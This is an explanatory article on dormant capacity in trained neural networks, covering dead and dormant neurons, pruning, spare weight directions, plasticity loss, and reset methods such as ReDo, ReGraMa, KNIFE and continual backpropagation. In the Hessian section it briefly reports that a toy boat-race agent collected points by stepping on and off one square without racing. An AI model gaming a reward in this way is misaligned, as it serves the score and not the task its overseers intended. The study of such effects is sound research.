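# Dormant capacity in trained neural networks and what later training can use it for

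## What counts as unused capacity in a neural network

Dormant capacity is a loose name for the parts of a trained neural network that contribute little to what it currently does. Some neurons may output nothing on any input that anyone has tried. Some weights can be removed with little loss of accuracy. There are also many ways to change the weights together that barely affect the outputs. Engineers care about dormant capacity because a smaller network runs faster, and because networks sometimes stop learning during long training runs. It also matters to anyone who vouches for a model's abilities, because people can train a released model further, and dormant capacity is one place where a new ability could go. Further training can also bring out an ability the model already had, and the two cases may look the same from the outside.

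### Neurons, weights and training

An artificial neuron is a small function. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed curve, the activation function. In the notation of Lederer (2021), in *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, slightly simplified, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ has the output

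a = f(z), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Neurons are grouped into layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The activation function must be nonlinear, because a stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. A popular choice is ReLU, the rectified linear unit, f(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero, so its slope is 1 for positive sums and 0 for negative ones.

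Training sets the values of the network's parameters, which are its weights and biases. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples. A parameter doesn't change in a step where its gradient is zero.

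Large language models go through this process in two stages. Pretraining is the long first run on broad data, which produces the base model. Fine-tuning continues from those weights on a smaller and usually narrower dataset. It can use example answers for the model to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) or rewards for the model's own attempts (reinforcement learning).

### Inactive neurons, removable weights and spare directions

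Inactive neurons are the easiest form of dormant capacity to count, because this only requires running data through the network and recording which neurons respond. A neuron is dead if its output is zero on every input tested. Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, test on the entire training set and also require that the neuron's output stay at zero for the rest of training. The choice of inputs matters a good deal, because a neuron that responds only to Welsh poetry will look dead in any sample that contains none.

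A weight can be in use and still be expendable. Pruning means deleting weights, neurons or layers, and researchers usually compare the share deleted with the accuracy lost. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues built a method that pushes neurons to fall silent while an image classifier trains, and removes those that do. Their classifier for the ImageNet photo collection scored 75.0% with all its weights, 71.5% with about 80% of them gone, and 66.3% with about 90% gone. An older method, SNAP, removed 81% of the weights and left accuracy at 28.3%. The number of removable weights therefore depends on the pruning method and on how much accuracy one is prepared to lose. In these experiments it also depended on timing, since the surviving weights kept training after each deletion and could make up for some of the damage.

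A spare direction is a combined change to a network's weights that barely alters its outputs on inputs it already handles. For example, two neurons might always give the same output and both feed a third. If one connecting weight increases and the other decreases by the same amount, the third neuron receives exactly the same total input as before. Both neurons are active, and the spare direction belongs to no single neuron or weight.

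Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, look for these directions in a trained network with weights θ₀. They define a loss that measures only how far a changed network's outputs drift from the original's:

L(θ) = ½ × the average over inputs x of ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)‖²

At θ₀ this loss is zero and so is its gradient. For a small change δ to the weights, what remains is curvature:

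L(θ₀ + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of them. The outputs change quickly along directions with large eigenvalues, while directions with eigenvalues near zero are spare. Huang and colleagues use this to define an "effective null fraction", the share of directions along which a step of 1% of the weights' overall size raises L by at most 0.05. In image classifiers, the fraction grew with the width of the network and shrank as the number of image classes rose, but it was large even for the smallest network on the hardest task.

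In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) computed the full Hessian of the ordinary training loss for a network of about 5,000 parameters. Most of its eigenvalues were close to zero, which means the loss had almost no curvature in most directions. This is partly because the Hessian late in training is roughly a sum of one rank-one matrix per training example, so a network with M parameters, a single output and N examples has at least M − N directions with almost no curvature. Redundant data increases the number of these directions. On artificial data with between 2 and 50 classes, the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes.

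A direction is spare only relative to what someone checked. Huang and colleagues moved an image classifier of 22 million parameters along its spare directions while holding its outputs steady on 512 photographs. The weights changed by 1.3% in size, and accuracy on ImageNet, which the procedure did not use, dropped by less than 1%. But the network's internal representations of images became less similar to the original's than those of an untrained network were. In a toy boat race, they held only the agent's game score steady, and three of ten runs ended with an agent that stepped on and off a single square to collect points and made no progress round the track.

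The three kinds overlap. A dead ReLU neuron is an example of all three because it is silent, and its weights can be removed, or its outgoing weights set to any value, without changing the network's outputs on the tested inputs. A network with no silent neurons can still have many removable weights and spare directions.

### The dormancy score

Exact silence is a strict standard, and a neuron that barely responds may be almost as idle. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who worked mainly with networks that play Atari games, therefore score each neuron against the others in its layer. For neuron i in a layer of H neurons, with hᵢ(x) for its output on input x, the score is

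sᵢ = mean |hᵢ(x)| ÷ [ (1/H) × Σₖ mean |hₖ(x)| ]

A neuron's score is its mean absolute activation over a sample of inputs, divided by the average of that mean across its layer. A neuron is dormant at threshold τ if its score is τ or less.

If a layer's four neurons have mean absolute activations of 2.0, 1.5, 0.49 and 0.01, the layer's average is 1.00. With a threshold of 0.025 times that average, only the last neuron is dormant.

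| Neuron | Mean absolute activation | Score | Dormant at τ = 0.025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | no |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | no |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.49 | no |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | yes |

The scores in a layer always average 1. Sokar and colleagues write that they sum to 1, but their formula makes them sum to the number of neurons, here 4. Dividing by the layer's average makes layers with different activation scales comparable. For example, multiplying all four activations by ten doesn't change the scores.

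Dividing by the layer's average can also make a neuron count as dormant when its own activation hasn't changed. Suppose the first neuron's activation jumps to 200 while the others stay the same. The layer's average is now 50.5, so the third neuron's score falls from 0.49 to just under 0.01, and it counts as dormant. The threshold is also a judgement call; Sokar and colleagues use 0, 0.025 and 0.1 at different points.

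A neuron can also have a high score without being useful. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish dormant neurons from saturated ones. Their example is a neuron that uses tanh, an S-shaped activation function with outputs between −1 and 1. If the neuron's output is stuck near 1 on every input, its high activity keeps it from being counted as dormant, but it passes on almost no information and its slope is close to zero. Some researchers prefer a measure that multiplies a neuron's activation by the size of its weights, which partly reflects how much the rest of the network relies on it.

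### Why a dead neuron cannot learn

Consider one ReLU neuron with sum z and output a = max(0, z). It feeds the next layer through outgoing weights vₖ, so neuron k of that layer receives vₖa as part of its own sum. Write gₖ for the rate at which the loss changes with that sum. On a single training example the chain rule gives:

for an incoming weight, ∂L/∂wⱼ = (Σₖ gₖvₖ) × f′(z) × xⱼ

for an outgoing weight, ∂L/∂vₖ = gₖ × a

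The gradient for the bias is the first expression without xⱼ. If z is negative, the slope f′(z) is zero, so the gradients of the incoming weights and the bias are zero however large the network's error is. The output a is also zero, which makes the gradients of the outgoing weights zero. When z is negative on every training example, each term in the total is zero, and gradient descent leaves all of the neuron's weights unchanged. More training on the same inputs has no effect on them as long as the layers below don't change. A regularization penalty can still shrink the weights, but it does so without responding to the network's error on the task.

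This argument holds only if the neuron outputs zero on every training example. Lederer gives a toy network in which a tanh neuron feeds a ReLU neuron, with one positive weight each. A negative input makes the ReLU output zero, so neither weight receives a gradient. If the next input is positive, both weights receive a gradient and training changes them again, unless the prediction is already perfect. Lederer concludes that ReLU neurons are often inactive for a step but rarely for a whole training run.

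Neurons that go fully silent tend to stay silent, and Dufort-Labbé and colleagues offer an explanation. Each step of ordinary training uses only a sample of the data, which adds noise to the weight updates of live neurons. Sometimes this noise silences a neuron. A silent neuron has no gradient, so its weights no longer receive the noise that might reactivate it. The researchers tested this on small networks that read handwritten digits. When they replaced the natural noise with artificial noise that also changed the weights of silent neurons, far fewer silent neurons accumulated.

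### What can revive it, and why death is a matter of degree

A dead neuron's own weights receive no gradient, so something else has to change before it can become active again. Its inputs xⱼ are the outputs of earlier neurons, which may still be training. If those outputs shift enough to make the sum z positive on some example, the slope is 1 again and the gradient returns. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, found a pattern consistent with this in a six-layer language model. In the last layer, 12.5% of the neurons were silent in the first batch of training, and nearly all of them later became active. In the first layer, which has the fewest trainable components before it, almost none of the initially silent neurons did. New data can also reactivate a neuron, since one that was silent throughout pretraining may respond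 to something in the fine-tuning set.

The other route is reinitialization. Sokar and colleagues give a dormant neuron new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero. If the neuron was fully silent, this reset doesn't change the network's outputs. But the neuron now responds to some inputs, so the gradient for its outgoing weights, gₖ × a, is no longer zero and those weights begin to change. Once they are nonzero, the incoming weights receive a gradient too.

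All of this is clearest for ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed a smooth alternative, GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls at or below z. Large positive sums pass through almost unchanged, and moderately negative sums give small negative outputs. At z = −1 the output is about −0.16 and the slope about −0.08, so a neuron there can still learn. At z = −5 both are smaller in size than one hundred-thousandth. The gradient is not exactly zero, but a neuron that sits there on every input would take impractically long to recover. *IGLU* (2026), which proposes another activation function, also notes that GELU has negligible gradients for strongly negative sums.

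With a smooth activation function, no natural threshold separates live neurons from dead ones, so researchers have to choose one. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues call such a neuron inactive if the size of its output stays below a small tolerance, which they set at 0.01 when they tracked silent neurons during training. The number of "dead neurons" counted in a GELU network therefore depends partly on the chosen threshold.

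### Plasticity loss and catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting and plasticity loss are two problems in later training that are easy to confuse. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. Plasticity is how well a trained network learns new data under a fixed training budget, and plasticity loss is its decline as training goes on.

Klein and colleagues define plasticity loss by comparing two networks given the same training on the newest task. One starts from the weights left by its earlier training and the other from random weights. The plasticity loss is the first network's final loss minus the second's. Suppose a network has learned task A to 90% accuracy and then gets 1,000 training steps on task B. It reaches 70% on B, while a network starting from random weights reaches 85% after the same steps. Measured in accuracy, the plasticity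 loss is 15 points. If the first network's accuracy on A has meanwhile dropped to 40%, that 50-point drop is forgetting.

Loss of plasticity and forgetting can each happen without the other. For example, resetting all the weights fully restores plasticity but erases everything the network has learned. For measuring plasticity loss in a pretrained language model, an earlier checkpoint of the same model is a more useful baseline than a fresh network, which would do far worse on almost any small dataset.

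Dormant neurons are an obvious possible cause of plasticity loss, because a neuron without a gradient cannot adapt to a later task. Klein and colleagues leave open whether dormant neurons cause the decline or only accompany it.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which is expensive when a model has billions of them or more. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation), freeze each pretrained weight matrix W₀ that they want to adapt and learn a small correction beside it:

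W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank of the correction, r, can be as small as 1. For a square matrix of width 12,288, the size in OpenAI's GPT-3, a correction of rank 4 has 98,304 trainable numbers, compared with about 151 million in the full matrix. A starts random and B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Training changes B first, just as it first changes the weights set to zero in a reinitialized neuron.

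*LoRA Without Regret*, a technical article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that LoRA, which trains a small correction to a network's weights, matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets but trains less efficiently once the data exceed the correction's capacity. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods can produce weight matrices with very different structure even when their scores match.

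### Free capacity and latent ability

When a model shows a skill after fine-tuning that it did not show before, one possible reason is free capacity, meaning room to learn something new without losing what the network already has. For example, an image classifier that tells cats from dogs might have fifty dead neurons. If an engineer reinitializes those neurons and trains only their weights on pictures of birds, the network could learn to recognise birds and still tell cats from dogs, even though its weights held nothing about birds beforehand.

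The other possible reason is latent ability, something the network has already learned but does not show in ordinary use. For example, a language model pretrained on a lot of French text might later be trained to answer every question in English. Twenty examples of French answers would then be enough to make it reply in French. Twenty examples are too few to teach a model French, so the ability must already have been there.

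Hu and colleagues found signs of the second kind of change in GPT-3. They took a rank-4 LoRA correction from one layer and measured how strongly the original matrix already acted along the same directions. The original matrix had a strength of 0.32 along those directions, compared with 0.02 along random ones, and the correction had a strength of 6.91. Fine-tuning had apparently amplified weak features that were already present by a factor of about 21. Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to be enough for every task. If the task was in a different language from the pretraining data, they thought retraining the whole model could well do better.

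More recent work improves models without gradient training. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise to the weights of pretrained language models and found many variants that beat the original on particular tasks. The noise itself contains no knowledge of mathematics or chemistry. They concluded that specialists in different tasks lie densely packed around the pretrained weights. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) casts some doubt on this conclusion. It leaves every weight frozen and adds a fixed random bias to the scores from which the model picks its next word. With the same steps for selecting variants and letting them vote, this also improves performance on reasoning tasks. Since no weights changed, the model cannot have stored anything new, and the natural interpretation is that it already had the ability. However, some of the gain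 may come from making many attempts and choosing well among them.

Free capacity is harder to establish, and counting idle parts is not enough. Wild and Anderson counted how many neurons each layer of their language model ended up using, then trained a new model with only that many. The smaller model performed substantially worse and left a similar share of its neurons silent. If the original's silent neurons had been pure surplus, the smaller model should have performed about as well and used nearly all of its neurons. Yet Wild and Anderson could permanently switch off the original model's silent neurons 50,000 steps into a million-step run with no measurable loss of accuracy. Perhaps the extra width helps early in training, before the set of neurons a network uses has stabilized. Either way, the only direct test of free capacity is to train the network on something new and then check how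 well it retains what it had already learned.

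## Atari-playing networks whose neurons fell silent

Game-playing agents are a good place to look for dormant neurons because the data they learn from keep changing. Sokar and colleagues followed such agents through training and found that more and more neurons fell silent. Their dormancy score compares a neuron's average activity with its layer's. They then built ReDo, a method that makes silent neurons trainable again, so their work is an early test of whether later training can use idle neurons. Other researchers have since disputed whether activity is the right thing to measure.

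### The agents and what they learn from

Most of the experiments used DQN (deep Q-network), an agent that learns Atari games from the screen. Its network takes a game state s and estimates, for each possible action a, the total future reward Q(s, a), with later rewards counting for less. The agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on samples from it. For each stored step, training pulls Q(s, a) towards the target

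r + γ × max over a′ of Q̄(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the next state, γ is a discount factor of 0.99, and Q̄ is a slightly older copy of the same network. The agent therefore learns partly from its own estimates. When those estimates change, the targets change too, even for a game step the agent recorded long ago.

Sokar and colleagues tested DQN on 17 Atari games and DrQ(ε), a related but more data-efficient agent, on 26. They also tested SAC (soft actor-critic), an agent for continuous control, on four simulated robots. They counted neurons as dormant only if their score was exactly zero, and found that the dormant share rose during training in all three agents.

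Few of these neurons recovered. In DQN's next-to-last layer, the dormant neurons increasingly overlapped with those that had been dormant earlier. Deleting every neuron that fell dormant did not affect the agent's scores.

### Shifting targets and repeated updates

This problem is less severe in ordinary supervised learning. Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 passes through the data. The share of dormant neurons fell when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when the labels were shuffled every 20 passes, jumping sharply at each shuffle.

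An Atari agent's inputs change as well as its targets, since a better player sees different parts of the game. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained agents on a fixed set of recorded games, and dormancy still grew. It declined when they also replaced the shifting targets with fixed random ones, so they concluded that shifting targets are the main source of dormancy. Klein and colleagues describe the wider evidence on shifting targets as conflicting. Other researchers have argued that new targets should in theory require changes only in the output layer, and so have more to do with forgetting than with plasticity loss.

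A sudden change of targets can silence neurons through the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to memorize random labels and then changed the labels. They used Adam, a common optimizer that divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. The size estimate adapts more slowly, so just after the change it is much smaller than the average, and Adam takes huge steps. These steps silenced most of the ReLU neurons. Adjusting two of Adam's settings prevented this. Adam's huge steps can't be the only cause, because neurons also went dormant in the CIFAR-10 classifier, which used a simpler optimizer without that division.

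Dormancy also depends on the replay ratio, the number of gradient updates per step of play. DQN's default is 0.25, or one update every four steps. When Sokar and colleagues raised it to 0.5, 1 and 2, more neurons went dormant and scores fell. Cutting the learning rate to a quarter at a ratio of 1 helped, but the dormant share stayed high. Klein and colleagues think that a high replay ratio amplifies plasticity loss rather than starting it, since agents with ordinary ratios lose plasticity too.

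Two obvious remedies did little. Switching to leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 0.01 for negative sums where ReLU has zero, so that some gradient always gets through, reduced dormancy only slightly. The zero-gradient trap may therefore not be the whole explanation, although a slope of 0.01 still lets through only a hundredth of the gradient. Doubling or quadrupling the width of DQN's layers left the dormant share about the same and improved scores only a little.

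### How ReDo works

ReDo is short for "recycling dormant neurons". It interrupts normal training at regular intervals:

1. Train as usual for 1,000 updates.
2. Run a batch of 64 stored game steps through the network and compute each neuron's dormancy score.
3. Select every neuron with a score at or below the threshold τ. For DQN with its default settings τ was 0.025, and in most other Atari experiments it was 0.1.
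4. Give each selected neuron new random incoming weights, drawn from the same distribution as at the start of training.
5. Set its outgoing weights to zero, and resume training.

The last step protects what the network already does, because a reset neuron adds zero to the next layer whatever its new incoming weights are. Resetting a fully silent neuron therefore changes nothing in the next layer, and resetting a nearly silent one changes little. For example, a neuron with an output of 0.01 and an outgoing weight of 0.5 was adding only 0.005 before the reset.

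This protection is approximate when τ is above zero, because the score ignores the outgoing weights. With an outgoing weight of 50, the same neuron would have been adding 0.5, and losing that might well affect the next layer. Sokar and colleagues also tried random outgoing weights instead of zeros. The agents did worse, which the researchers attributed to the sudden change in the network's output.

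### What recycling gained

As the replay ratio increased, DQN's scores improved with ReDo but collapsed without it. The pattern was similar for a larger network and for DrQ(ε). Across the 17 games at a replay ratio of 1, ReDo also outperformed weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, and a method that periodically reinitializes a whole layer.

In another comparison, every agent got the same total number of updates. An agent with ReDo and a ratio of 1 played 2.5 million frames and scored about as well as an agent with a ratio of 0.25 that played 10 million. Plain DQN at a ratio of 1 did clearly worse.

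Performance collapsed when the researchers recycled the same number of neurons at random or recycled the most active ones instead. So the gain depends on which neurons are recycled, and adding fresh random weights anywhere in the network isn't enough.

The other measured gains were modest. In agents playing DemonAttack, the next-to-last layer, which has 512 neurons, had an effective rank (roughly the number of independent directions its activity uses) of 470.8 with ReDo and 449.2 without. On the simulated robots, ReDo brought no improvement at full network size, perhaps because those networks were already larger than the tasks required. Sokar and colleagues then shrank SAC's networks for Ant, a four-legged robot. At half width, the average return was 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without, and at quarter width it was 2,115 with ReDo and 2,016 without. The results varied so much between the five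 runs that neither difference is convincing.

### Were the silent neurons reusable?

Deleting dormant neurons did not hurt the agents' performance, and resetting them improved it. Together, these results are decent evidence that the network did not need the neurons for what it was doing, but that they could still be useful for later learning. Making them useful took an intervention such as resetting, since ordinary training left them dormant.

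Sokar and colleagues also took a network that had played DemonAttack for 40 million frames at a replay ratio of 1 and had many dormant neurons, and trained it to reproduce the outputs of a better agent. As this training went on, its performance got worse and more of its neurons went dormant. A randomly initialized network given the same training kept improving. However, the two networks differed in all their weights, so the experiment doesn't show that the dormant neurons caused the decline.

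The ReDo experiments also don't fully test for free capacity, because the agents kept playing the same game. Nobody gave them a second task and then checked how well they remembered the first. Rising scores suggest that recycling destroyed little of importance, but a rarely used skill could disappear without much effect on the average score. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on video streaming, notes that the dormancy score also depends on the inputs sampled. ReDo could therefore erase a neuron that the agent needs only at a late level of a game. Sokar and colleagues found about the same share of dormant neurons with batches of 32 and 1,024, but a larger batch doesn't help if the agent hardly ever reaches that level.

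### Measuring gradients instead of activity

A quiet neuron may still be learning, and a busy one may have stopped. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, argue that for later learning the second property is what counts. Their measure, GraMa, keeps the form of the dormancy score and replaces activity with the size of the gradient:

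Gᵢ = mean |∇ᵢL(x)| ÷ [ (1/H) × Σₖ mean |∇ₖL(x)| ]

Here ∇ᵢL(x) is the gradient that reaches neuron i on input x, and H is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron counts as inactive if G is at or below a threshold, usually 0.01.

They give three reasons why activity can be misleading in newer networks. Residual networks add the outputs of several branches together, so the activity after the addition doesn't show what each branch contributed. With activation functions other than ReLU, an output near zero doesn't necessarily mean that the neuron is idle. Normalization layers rescale a whole layer's values, which weakens the link between a neuron's activity and its behaviour.

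Liu, Wu and colleagues mainly tested BRO-net, which controls simulated bodies using a residual network with normalization. While BRO-net learned to make a simulated dog walk, ReDo missed many neurons with small gradients and reset many that were barely active but had large gradients. The researchers then built ReGraMa, which resets neurons as ReDo does but selects them by gradient. The scores below are averages over three runs, relative to BRO-net without resets.

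| Task | ReGraMa | ReDo |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, stand | 1.21 | 1.17 |
| Humanoid, run | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Dog, stand | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Dog, walk | 1.08 | 0.94 |

On three of the four tasks, ReDo was worse than doing nothing. Three runs is a small sample, but other experiments gave similar results. When the researchers made BRO-net deeper, ReGraMa kept its advantage, while ReDo lowered performance in the double-sized version. ReGraMa also did better in a controller based on a diffusion model (a network that produces actions by gradually removing noise) and in SAC with S-shaped activation functions.

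In a plain ReLU network, the two methods worked about equally well. Liu, Wu and colleagues offer a proof that a fully silent ReLU neuron always has a gradient score of zero. This holds for the gradient with respect to the neuron's summed input or incoming weights. But their formula uses the gradient with respect to the neuron's output, which need not be zero, because changing that output can still affect the loss.

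Two findings suggest that a small gradient usually doesn't mean a neuron has finished learning and works well, though it can. Deleting the neurons that ReGraMa selected did little harm to the dog's walking. And when the researchers followed 1,000 low-gradient neurons from early in training, none rose above the threshold again. The experiments cover three types of network, but none was a large transformer, the type behind language models.

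The number of inactive neurons is still informative about a network's performance. Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers with many different activation functions on a sequence of tasks. Networks with a larger share of inactive neurons tended to have lower final accuracy (a correlation of −0.51). That share was only weakly correlated with the size of the network's gradients (−0.11), so it was not just another measure of weak gradients.

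Both measures can miss a third kind of idle neuron. A ReLU neuron that is positive on every input has high activity and lets gradients through, but it acts as a linear function and adds no flexibility. In *Load Balancing Neurons*, Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) therefore measure a neuron's firing rate, the fraction of inputs on which its weighted sum is positive. In an image classifier that learned a long series of two-class problems, ReDo removed most of the silent neurons but left many firing on 75% to 95% of inputs. In another classifier, trained on a growing number of classes, 62.3% of neurons were dormant at the end with ReDo, compared with 50.0% without it.

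Robine and colleagues propose a method that, unlike a reset, can revive a silent neuron without erasing its weights. They add an offset to each neuron's sum. After each batch, they raise the offset by 0.001 if the neuron's average firing rate was too low, or lower it if the rate was too high. They tested the method on six Atari games with Rainbow, a later version of DQN. The agent with offsets scored higher than three versions of Rainbow without them in four games and tied for the best score in the other two.

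### Stagnant neurons in teams of agents

A gradient of a given size changes a small weight proportionally more than a large one. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Stagnant Neuron*, which studies teams of agents that play together. In these teams, each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and a "mixing network" combines the estimates into one value for the team. For each neuron, they divide the size of the gradient by the size of the incoming weights and average this ratio over a period of training. They call a neuron stagnant if its averaged ratio is below 0.25 of the layer's average.

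Suppose a layer has two neurons with equal gradients of size 0.01 and incoming weights of sizes 1 and 10. Their gradient-to-weight ratios are 0.01 and 0.001, which average 0.0055. Dividing each ratio by that average gives the first neuron a score of 1.82 and the second 0.18, so the second is stagnant. A measure based on gradients alone would score both at 1. The second neuron could still be very active, in which case ReDo would not reset it.

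Stagnant neurons were mainly in the mixing network. In one series of simulated StarCraft battles, the share of that network's neurons that were stagnant rose from 13% after 500,000 steps to 45% after 3 million. Liu, Gao and colleagues designed KNIFE, which replaces each stagnant neuron with three. The first is a frozen copy of the original. The second has new random weights and can learn. The third is a frozen copy of the second with its outgoing weights reversed in sign, so the two cancel out at first. The replacement therefore doesn't immediately change the network's output, even if the original neuron was active, whereas with ReDo this is guaranteed only for silent neurons.

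The researchers also swapped the targets of the two methods, which makes the comparison of the measures fairer. The table gives the percentage of battles won.

| Method and target | Single task | Two alternating tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 51.0 | 82.5 |
| ReDo, dormant neurons | 50.3 | 81.2 |
| ReDo, stagnant neurons | 55.2 | 88.0 |
| KNIFE, dormant neurons | 55.4 | 87.1 |
| KNIFE, stagnant neurons | 60.9 | 91.2 |
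| KNIFE, non-stagnant neurons | 46.1 | 77.5 |

The original ReDo did not help here, but applying the same reset to stagnant neurons gained four to six points. The KNIFE rows are a little harder to interpret because the standard version also treats "volatile" neurons, whose updates are unusually large for their weights.

Liu, Gao and colleagues call stagnant neurons the primary drivers of plasticity loss. To support this, they froze the gradients of some neurons in a network trained on a simple two-player game, and found that the more neurons they froze, the worse the network learned. But a network that can adjust fewer of its neurons would be expected to learn worse, so this test doesn't show that neurons which stagnate on their own hold learning back, and the swapped targets are better evidence for that.

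### Cause or symptom?

*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that gradient descent cannot train a network made up mostly of dead neurons. But it is unclear whether the partial dormancy in working agents causes their poor learning, or whether both result from something else, such as unstable updates after the targets shift.

Much of the evidence doesn't show whether dormancy comes before or after the problems that accompany it. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that dormancy rises and gradients collapse together in large, fully connected agents, and that agents with many of their connections removed largely avoid both. *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found weaker gradients and poorer behaviour in networks with many dormant neurons.

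ReDo is stronger evidence for a causal role, because it intervenes on the dormant neurons and performance improves. But a simple shortage of active neurons doesn't easily explain the experiments with wider networks. A network four times as wide with the same dormant share has about four times as many active neurons, yet it scored far below a normal-sized network with ReDo. Perhaps a steady supply of neurons with fresh weights matters more than the total number of active neurons.

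A network can also perform or learn poorly when few of its neurons are dormant. *PRIME* (2026), a study of drones that provide emergency communications, varied how often one reset method ran. More frequent resets lowered the dormant share but made the drones perform worse, apparently because the resets also destroyed useful features. Lillo and Cheney found settings in which accuracy fell although very few neurons were inactive, and Lyle and colleagues report that networks often lose plasticity without any saturated neurons. A low dormant count is therefore weak evidence that a network can still learn well. A high count is better evidence of a problem, but it doesn't show how much reactivating the neurons would help.

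## Image classifiers that stopped learning after many tasks

Plasticity loss is hard to study in Atari agents, because an agent that plays worse also collects different data. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) mainly used image classification, where researchers choose the data. They trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, and by the end the networks learned new tasks about as badly as a network with no hidden layers. Many neurons had died by then, but the networks had also changed in other ways, and later experiments show that some of those changes slow learning on their own.

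### Two thousand tasks of equal difficulty

The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet classes with 700 small images each. Each task was to tell two randomly chosen classes apart, such as cats and houses. The network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images, was tested on the other 200, and moved on to the next pair. It kept its weights between tasks, except those in the output layer, which the researchers reset to zero before each task. The tasks don't get harder and each test covers only the current pair, so a falling score means that the network has become worse at learning, not that it has forgotten earlier tasks.

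Accuracy on the early tasks reached 88%. With a learning rate of 0.01, the network did well on the first two tasks, but its accuracy later fell below that of a linear network. At lower learning rates, accuracy rose at first, then declined, and by the 2,000th task it was only slightly above the linear network's. In an earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) reported that accuracy fell from 89% to 77%.

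A linear network connects the pixels directly to the outputs. Here its only layer starts fresh with each task, so it cannot lose plasticity. A deep network that only matches the linear network's performance gets almost no benefit from its hidden layers.

Widening the networks reduced the loss of plasticity but did not prevent it. In a sequence of tasks that took less computation, each task shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. Networks with 100 neurons per layer lost the most plasticity, but even those with 10,000 lost some.

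The second large experiment was more conventional. An 18-layer residual network learned five classes from the CIFAR-100 photo collection, then ten, then fifteen, until it had all 100. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting was again not a factor. Because the task gets harder as classes accumulate, Dohare and colleagues compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The continually trained network was more accurate up to about 40 classes, then fell behind. With all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower, even though it was trained with batch normalization, L2 regularization (a penalty on large weights) and other standard techniques. Ordinary fine-tuning involves few changes of task, like the early stages of this experiment, and Dohare and colleagues expect plasticity loss to make little difference there.

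### Continual backpropagation

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used neurons as training goes on. It keeps a utility score u for every hidden neuron and updates it after each step:

u ← 0.99 × u + 0.01 × |h| × Σₖ |wₖ|

Here h is the neuron's current output and the wₖ are its outgoing weights. The score is a running average of how much the neuron sends to the next layer. ReDo's dormancy score ignores outgoing weights, so the two methods can replace different neurons. Given an active neuron with tiny outgoing weights and a quiet neuron with large ones, continual backpropagation would replace the active neuron, while ReDo would replace the quiet one.

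After each ordinary gradient step, the method does the following in every hidden layer:

1. Add one to each neuron's age and update its utility.
2. Count the neurons older than a set age, the maturity threshold. This was 100 updates for the ImageNet tasks and 1,000 for CIFAR-100.
3. Multiply that count by the replacement rate and add the result to a running total.
4. When the total exceeds 1, take the mature neuron with the lowest utility. Reset its weights as ReDo does, and set its utility and age to zero. Then subtract 1 from the total.

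The age limit is necessary because a new neuron's outgoing weights are zero, so its utility is also zero and it would otherwise be the next one replaced. Replacement is slow. In a layer of 512 neurons with a replacement rate of 0.00001, the number of neurons due for replacement grows by about 0.005 per step, so one is replaced about every 200 steps.

On the ImageNet tasks, continual backpropagation kept accuracy high for 5,000 tasks, and on CIFAR-100 it performed as well as a network trained from scratch. It also preserved something useful from earlier tasks, since on the 5,000th ImageNet task it reached its best accuracy in ten passes through the data, while a completely reinitialized network needed about 125. The method doesn't protect performance on old tasks, though, because its utility score reflects only current data.

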